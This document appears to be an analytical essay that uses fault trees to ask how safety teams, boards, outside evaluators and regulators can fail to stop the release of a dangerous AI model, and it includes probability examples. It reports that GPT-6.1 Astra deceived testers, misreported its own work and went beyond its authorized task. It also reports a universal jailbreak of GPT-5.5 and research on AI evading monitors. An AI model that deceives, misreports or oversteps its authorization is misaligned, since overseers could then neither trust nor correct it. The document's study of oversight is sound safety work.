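OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from several departments. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the group reads the Capabilities Report and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can then ask for deeper research, such as tests by human experts or outside evaluators. It also judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. The group recommends for or against deployment, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

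A recommendation against deployment counts as an objection even if leadership rejects it, so leadership's power to overrule the group matters for top event B but has no direct effect on A. It could affect A indirectly if members stop raising objections that they expect leadership to overrule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI take this power away from its leadership.

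If the results of the automated tests stay below their warning levels, the group may conclude that the model is not highly capable and recommend no further action. This is efficient when the tests are good, but when they miss something, the group commits a command fault, meaning that it reasons soundly from a wrong report.

The group could also pass a dangerous model by applying its own threshold correctly. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The tree's threshold for danger is much lower, so a model that might kill 200 people could count as dangerous in the tree without meeting OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's May 2026 document narrows this gap by covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

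The group can also reach a lenient judgment by comparing OpenAI with other companies, because it considers the risk that rival models already pose when assessing safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. It may do this only if the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change publicly, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. This reasoning is fair for one company in isolation, but if several developers adopt it, each can use the others' releases to justify its own.

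Anthropic (2023) introduced a comparable document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 requires extra approval when a decision to proceed rests partly on such a comparison. Both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve. This adds a check at a point where a review group could easily persuade itself to agree.

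The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. If employees are equally unsure, a warning could go to people who have no power to act on it. The institute criticized xAI more severely, for having no procedure that linked crossing a risk threshold to a deployment decision. Without such a procedure, a test could work perfectly and give a clear result, yet nobody would be responsible for objecting.

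A review group may also never hear about a release. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint safety board to approve certain deployments. In 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without that board's approval. The trial counts as a release under the definition used here because members of the public were using the model, though the companies may have thought of it as a test before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023. If the report is right, nobody triggered the board's review, so its expertise had no effect on whether the trial began.

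In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development or deployment, and that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions. This wording would allow some decisions to go ahead without the group seeing them. The group's duties could also change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Still, OpenAI's internal process can delay a release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

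### The board committee

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. Its members do not run the product teams, which should make it easier for them to object. But they depend on other people for almost everything they know about a model.

A committee like this is especially vulnerable to command faults. The safety team tests the model, the review group reads the team's report, management reads the group's recommendation, and the committee hears from management. If the safety team tested the wrong version, everyone after it could work carefully and still approve a dangerous model. Each summary can also lose information. A review group might report that it was "confident, with reservations about two of the biology tests", and the committee might hear only that the group was confident.

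Formal power doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework gave the board a veto over deployment decisions, as MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported. But directors can't veto a release they learn about afterwards, and they are unlikely to veto one that looks safe in every document they receive. A committee could reduce its dependence on management by meeting the safety team in private or hiring its own expert to examine the test results.

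European rules add another board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee serious risks from OpenAI's models for EU purposes under the OpenAI governance document. They could be a separate overseer if they receive their own evidence and have time to assess it. If they receive the same papers as the committee, more people will review the risks using the same information.

### Employees who speak up

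Employees outside the formal review may notice something the official tests miss, because they use the model every day. At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company applies it. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations, although the company limits access to highly sensitive information.

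This channel has two weaknesses. First, an employee has to know enough to ask for the summary, which may leave out the detail that would have caused alarm. Second, a complaint that the company broke its own policy is not quite an objection to a release, because an employee might think the model is dangerous even though everybody followed the rules.

Warnings can also get lost inside a company. At OpenAI, the agents' message board was spotted before the Hugging Face attack, but the warning only made it partway through the company. The same could happen to a warning about a planned release.

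Fear is harder to investigate than a lost message, because people who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to admit it. Anthropic tried to address this in a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, which provided for anonymous reports by staff. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of an employer.

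A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has punished people for speaking up. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni and Korbak believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI had given him this reason only orally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations and had implied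 that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that all three fired researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

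The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI's statement did not specify what information the employees had mishandled, and the employees could describe only what they said they had been told. Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI had tolerated open criticism. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts that, before the dismissals, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

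The dismissals could make the event "does not voice the finding" more likely in future, but they are not an example of it, because none of these accounts describes OpenAI suppressing an objection to a particular release. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. This account is secondhand, and Balesni is in a dispute with the company. But whether employees speak up depends on what they believe will happen to them, and they could be afraid even if every dismissal was justified. Clear written rules on what staff may discuss with outside evaluators would help honest employees whether or not the dismissals were justified.

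The dismissals also show that "employees who speak up" and "the safety team" partly overlap as overseers. The employees who know enough to object convincingly may well be on the safety team, so losing one of them can weaken both forms of oversight.

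## How can outside evaluators, institutes and regulators fail to object?

The six-event branch for a developer's safety team, which runs from a review that nobody triggers to an objection that comes too late, also applies to outsiders. But a safety team can usually access the model whenever it needs to, while outsiders mostly see what the developer shows them, when the developer chooses, and some see nothing before the public does.

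The table covers the main outside overseers as of early December 2026. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are research organizations that examine AI models, lately while working inside the companies that develop them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are government bodies that test models by agreement with developers.

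| Overseer | What it can see | When it sees it | What it can do | Most credible basic events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | During development, since October 2026 | Publish findings, subject to redactions | Tests miss the danger, because six people cannot read everything |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Selected models, records and staff | During training and internal use, in short pilots | Report to OpenAI and publish with restrictions | Nobody triggers a release review; lacks access |
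| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share, sometimes with safeguards reduced | Often shortly before release | Advise the developer and publish | Sees the wrong version; too late |
| CAISSI | Models that developers share | Before and after release | Advise the developer and publish | Nobody triggers a review; does not voice the finding |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model if it opens an evaluation | Mostly once the model is on the EU market | Restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines | Too late |
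| California | Public reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | At release, at intervals, or after an incident | Sue for penalties | Too late |
| New York | Similar reports | From January 2027 | Sue for penalties | Too late |
| China's internet regulator | Filings for public services in China | Before public launch | Withhold approval | Tests look for banned content, not dangerous abilities |
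| Journalists and independent researchers | Published documents, leaks and released models | Usually after release | Publish | Lacks access; too late |

An overseer that first sees a model after release cannot object beforehand, so its failure to object is certain. An input that is certain to occur makes no difference to an AND gate, so this overseer gives no protection against top event A, however large its fines. Fear of the fines could make a developer more careful, but that benefit would appear as a lower failure rate on the developer's own branches.

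### GPT-5.5 and the safeguards the UK institute could not check

The UK institute has no legal right to see a model or delay its release. It and its American counterpart have access to OpenAI's models through voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which the institute had tested beforehand. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute considered it the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic was keeping Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the public. OpenAI instead offered a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on its safeguards. The model was supposed to refuse worrying requests about hacking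 unless they came from users OpenAI had vetted.

The case for releasing the model therefore depended on the safeguards, so the institute tested them. After six hours of work, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works in general rather than for a single request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But the institute was unable to run the tests needed to verify that configuration, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

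The institute's first round of testing went as it should. The institute had access and found a weakness, and OpenAI learned of it before launch. The fix then gave the institute a new plan to judge, and its branch failed at the second event, "lacks access or sees the wrong version". Transformer did not explain why the tests could not run. If the institute simply ran out of days, the problem was closer to the sixth event, "too late". A working copy of the final version would solve an access problem, while a shortage of time would require a later launch date. Nothing in the account suggests that the institute misread a result or kept one quiet.

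The case also doesn't show that top event A occurred. Transformer avoided calling GPT-5.5 dangerous. It noted that the new safeguards might hold, and that OpenAI also monitored requests and banned suspicious accounts. It complained that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

A second check by the institute might have reduced the chance of missing a weakness that remained after the fix. Suppose OpenAI's testers would miss such a weakness 40% of the time and the institute would miss it 30% of the time. If the misses were independent, both would miss it 12% of the time. If the weaknesses that got past OpenAI's testers were harder to find, and the institute missed 60% of those, both would miss a weakness 24% of the time, which is still less than the 40% for OpenAI's testers alone.

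A similar gap had appeared when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, served as the outside evaluator for GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that ARC still needed to experiment on the final version and do its own additional training before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

Outside evaluators sometimes want to test a version that differs from the released one, as OpenAI's own safety team does. When the UK institute measured the hacking ability of OpenAI models in other tests, it had the filters for hacking requests switched off. OpenAI said this setup did not reflect ordinary deployment. Such a test can't show whether the filters work, so an institute also needs the version with the final safeguards, which tends to exist only in the last days before launch.

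Nearly 200 early-access partners also gave OpenAI feedback on GPT-5.5 before the release, according to a passage of the system card that ConductAtlas reproduces. But they were trying the model on their own work, and a company testing a coding assistant is unlikely to notice that it would also help with a burglary.

### From testing the finished model to working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the last version of a model shortly before release is not enough. A model may do serious damage inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs, and evaluation awareness is a further problem. This tree excludes damage during internal use, but poor procedures and evaluation awareness could affect any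 release.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 researchers and practitioners put their names to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

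- The developer does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and does not make payment depend on the findings.
- Several evaluators with different expertise take part, and can say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for limited reasons.
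- The developer cannot punish an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off its funding.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

These conditions would make most of the six events less likely. For example, better access reduces the chance that evaluators see the wrong version, and protection from retaliation makes it easier for them to voice a finding. But the letter sets no minimum time between an evaluator receiving the final version and the launch, so a company could meet all five conditions and still hand over the model the night before.

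### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

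Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

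METR's first large report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

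Readers learned less about the missing evidence from one of METR's earlier reviews, the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR noted that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Redactions don't necessarily prevent an objection. METR could tell Anthropic's leadership that a model should not be released and give its full reasons. If it did so on the record before launch, the objection would count even if the public never saw it. Redactions do more harm to other overseers, such as a regulator or journalist who has only the published version.

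Access seems to have changed METR's beliefs. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration but concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. He also quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Her comment is public and METR is a listed overseer, but the comment does not count as an objection in this tree because it did not concern a planned release.

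### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo is looking for signs that models could covertly work against their developers and checking whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR is to examine OpenAI's monitoring and its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Goodfire analyzes models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses after training to find out whether a model deceives or manipulates people.

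*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read their raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

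OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Every model is internal-only until its release, so on a plain reading, Transluce could not publish a warning about a model in time to stop its release. Transluce could still object before launch through the board's Safety and Security Committee. It will give the committee its complete findings and can raise disputes about access directly with the committee.

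Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person Apollo team working inside OpenAI for four months. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff the team can speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that its METR assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

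Limits on whom assessors can talk to may matter as much as limits on the data they can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on the approved list. An engineer who wanted to quietly mention a skipped test might therefore decide not to.

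Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing information from its discussions with OpenAI unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz was glad of the program and thought the four assessors were good choices, but he did not accept that it fulfilled Altman's promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The article also reported that the limits might prevent a definitive finding.

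The assessors may still see more of a model's development than outsiders usually have. The larger difficulty for this tree is that their work, as the published descriptions present it, doesn't include judging whether a particular model is fit for release. OpenAI said the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. An assessor could volunteer an objection, but the first event on its branch, "nobody triggers a review", is the normal case. Transluce's work may help most on another branch. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception, the safety team can fix the tests before using them on the next model.

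### Funding, friendships and time

An evaluator that depends on the developer may be slower to see a problem (the fourth event) or to mention one (the fifth). Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve participating staff.

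Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the consulting firm, seems less consistent with the open letter, which asks evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture's staff could still do careful work, but they would have more to lose by offending the client. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assessment looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which is at least some evidence of independence.

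In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

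METR's conduct offers some reassurance about the friendships. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced in March 2026. METR also told readers how much of the November evidence Anthropic had removed. An evaluator anxious to please would probably have done neither, though Anthropic did agree to both projects. The point about revocable authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic granted METR its access and could presumably end it, however independent METR's staff may be.

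The shortage of people and time has already affected an investigation. The three outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If several evaluators used similar agents to read the same records, the agents might all overlook the same thing, and this shared failure would keep all the evaluators from objecting.

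### The American center

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which made voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release. Its first evaluation, conducted jointly with the UK institute, covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model gave "answers that should have been prevented" when testers tried jailbreaks, and that this was consistent with existing research on AI systems. That interpretation was probably fair for a model that completed only 36% of the apprentice-level hacking tasks. With a much more capable model, evaluators could easily misjudge a result by reasoning that other systems have the same weakness.

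Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary on a news aggregator, reports that one director of the center lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and that a replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. The center has a budget of $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its assessments. An Associated Press report in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

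None of this shows that the center has stopped testing models or that anyone has suppressed a finding. The center could be sending developers blunt private warnings. But an objection has to leave a record that someone can check, and outsiders currently have few such records. Political supervision also makes the failure "does not voice the finding" more plausible, because the people who could soften a warning may want the model released.

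In early August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The framework covers hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), so a test under it could miss a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and CBS News later reported that it was still not public (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). As long as the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a given model should have been reviewed but was not.

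Some official guidance covers internal use. In October, CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents while a company trains or tests AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover near misses and "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed and undermines the operator's rules or security. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists shutting down undesired behavior and notifying the government among the recommended steps. The practices are voluntary, so a company can ignore them without breaking any rule.

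The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is also voluntary. The signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI has presented its four assessors as part of keeping that pledge. The accord may have brought more evaluators into the companies, but it gives no government body the power to hold back a model. The administration has not specified how it will monitor compliance, according to Head Topics.

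### What regulators can do before a release

Regulators can compel companies in ways that evaluators can't, but most of their powers apply at or after release.

The European Commission can go further than the American states. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines. However, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

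The Commission may still hear about a model early. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's criteria for systemic risk, and this could prompt an early question. The Act presumes that a model meets the criteria when its training uses more than a set amount of computation. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice also promise to send a report on the model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on the market. If the report arrives on launch day, even excellent officials would have no time to object before release.

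California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties, but the law does not require developers to wait for anyone's approval. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, so the attorney general could be warned before launch. To stop the launch, he would then have to persuade the developer or find a court willing to act quickly.

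Regulators usually act after the harm. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. ITPro reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". States can therefore take action over conduct inside a company. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the leading AI companies may produce evidence that helps with later models.

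New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a regulator could have invoked that rule before a launch. The later version, which closely follows California's law, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

Several state bills would add private auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some legal protection, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. An Illinois proposal, HB 4705/SB 3261, builds on the California and New York laws by having someone check that companies follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer. Such an audit could catch a developer that skipped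 a required test, but it would be less useful against a dangerous model that met every requirement of a weak policy.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, companies wait for approval before launching such a service. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, such as models used only internally.

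This is a real veto, but the assessment concentrates on problems in a model's output, such as politically prohibited content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A model could pass and still be able to break into well-protected computer networks. Even if the officials followed the procedure perfectly, this would be the third event on the regulator's branch, "its tests do not reveal the danger".

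### Journalists and independent researchers

Reporters and unaffiliated researchers have no obligations to the developer, so they are less likely to keep a finding quiet. But most get access to a model on the same day as everyone else, so they are unlikely to have a finding before then, and the analyst can't assume that somebody will leak the test results earlier.

News reporting can still improve the other branches of the fault tree. Days before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open in negotiations. The reporting may not have caused the change, but if it did, it gave METR more freedom to speak.

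Independent researchers have a better chance of finding a flaw and objecting before the public launch when a developer releases a model in stages. This requires the developer to include independent researchers among the first vetted users, allow them to speak, and leave enough time between stages for them to finish their work.

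## How do veto, advice and publication change the logic?

China's internet regulator can withhold approval for a public launch, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against one, and a newspaper can only print what it knows. These differences don't matter for top event A, release without objection, because A requires every listed overseer to stay silent. If each of three overseers fails to object to a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, the probability of A is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

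Powers do matter for top event B, release not stopped, because a developer may be able to go ahead after an overseer has objected.

### What each power adds to a branch

For B, every branch starts from the fault "this overseer does not stop the release". The immediate cause is either that the overseer made no objection in time or that its objection had no effect. How an objection can have no effect depends on the overseer's power.

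With a binding veto, an objection is enough to stop the release, so the branch fails only through silence. A developer could still launch without telling the veto holder, but that case is already included under silence in the tree because nobody triggered a review.

If someone can overrule the veto, the branch also fails when they do. Advice fails if the decision-makers ignore it. Publication works only if a chief executive, regulator or court learns of the objection and acts before the launch.

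For one overseer of each main kind, the tree looks like this:

```
A developer releases a dangerous model                  (top event B)
  INHIBIT gate, condition: the model is dangerous
    No overseer stops the release
      AND gate
        Veto holder does not stop it
          has not objected by the release date
        Adviser does not stop it
          OR gate
            has not objected by the release date
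            has objected, but the developer disregards it
        Publisher does not stop it
          OR gate
            has not objected by the release date
            has objected, but nobody able to stop the
              release acts in time
```

Let *s* be the probability that an overseer stays silent about a dangerous model, and *h* the probability that the developer disregards an objection once the overseer has made it. The branch fails if the overseer stays silent, or if it objects and the developer disregards the objection, so the probability of failure is *s* + (1 − *s*)*h*.

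Simply adding *s* and *h* would be wrong, because the developer can't disregard an objection that nobody made. Since *h* covers only the cases with an objection, the formula holds even if silence and disregard are related. The other powers need only a different letter:

| Power | How the overseer can fail to stop the release | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Binding veto | Silence | *s* |
| Veto that someone can overrule | Silence, or someone overrules it (*o*) | *s* + (1 − *s*)*o* |
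| Advice | Silence, or the developer disregards it (*h*) | *s* + (1 − *s*)*h* |
| Publication | Silence, or nobody able to stop the release acts in time (*n*) | *s* + (1 − *s*)*n* |

Advice and a veto that someone can overrule have the same formula but differ in what happens if nobody acts. A chief executive who reads neither memo will delay the launch if either is a veto, and launch on schedule if both are advice. This difference should usually make *o* smaller than *h*, although an executive determined to launch could push both close to 1.

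An overseer may also have more than one power. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, can advise a developer and publish its findings. Its objection fails only if the developer disregards the advice and nobody acts on the publication. If those two failures are independent, the branch fails with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*hn*. Adding more powers can't reduce this below *s*, the probability that the institute misses the danger, because it can't warn anyone about a danger it hasn't found.

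### Three overseers in numbers

Suppose that one overseer has a binding veto, one advises and one publishes. All the values here are assumed, and all the failures are independent. Each overseer stays silent about 20% of dangerous models, the developer disregards half of the advice it gets, and nobody acts in time on 90% of published objections. The branches then fail with these probabilities:

- veto: 0.2
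- advice: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6
- publication: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92

Given a dangerous model, the probability of B is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.92, or about 0.110. That is nearly 14 times the probability of A.

If there are 1,000 dangerous models, the veto holder stops 800 of them. The adviser objects to 160 of the other 200, and the developer accepts 80 of those objections, which leaves 120 models. The publisher objects to 96 of those, but somebody acts in time on only about 10. The developer releases the remaining models, about 110 in all. Nobody objected to 8 of them, so about 102 were released over an objection.

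The two top events also give different answers about what to improve:

| Change | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.110 |
| Veto holder's silence falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.055 |
| Adviser's silence falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.101 |
| Publisher's silence falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.109 |
| Developer disregards a quarter of advice instead of half | 0.008 | 0.074 |
| Adviser gets a binding veto | 0.008 | 0.037 |

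Someone with money to improve one overseer's tests would have no reason to prefer any of the three based on A, but should choose the veto holder based on B. Improving the publisher's tests would barely change B, because most of the extra objections would have no effect.

The last row assumes that the adviser would object as often with a veto as without one, which might not be true. A wrong recommendation has little consequence for the adviser, whereas a mistaken veto could make the company lose a launch. Suppose the new veto holder stayed silent about 40% of dangerous models instead of 20%. A would double to 0.016, so more dangerous models would reach the public without any objection on record. B would still fall from 0.110 to 0.074, so fewer dangerous models would reach the public overall. In this example, the veto is better than advice as long as its holder stays silent less than 60% of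 the time.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Because the veto is binding, publication matters only when the veto holder has stayed silent, so *n* has to be the probability for those cases. If the veto holder had never seen the evidence, a newspaper article could supply it, and *n* would be fairly low. But if the veto holder had read the same evidence and judged the model safe, an article repeating it would probably change nothing.

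### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done.

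The stop came before release, so neither A nor B occurred. It is less clear which power caused it. Both articles draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report, and neither names a body that objected. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against the release and persuaded the leadership, or the leadership may have read the test results and decided on its own. Under OpenAI's published rules the group only advises, so if it did object, the company followed its advice.

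The decision came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has previously presented new products. This suggests that OpenAI will sometimes accept a safety argument at an awkward moment. But one case isn't enough to estimate *h*. An outsider would need to know how many recommendations OpenAI's leadership has received and how many it has rejected, counting only those about dangerous models. No public count seems to exist. Poor communication and a habit of exceeding instructions are serious faults in a model that works on its own, but the articles don't establish that GPT-6.1 Astra met the tree's definition of a dangerous model.

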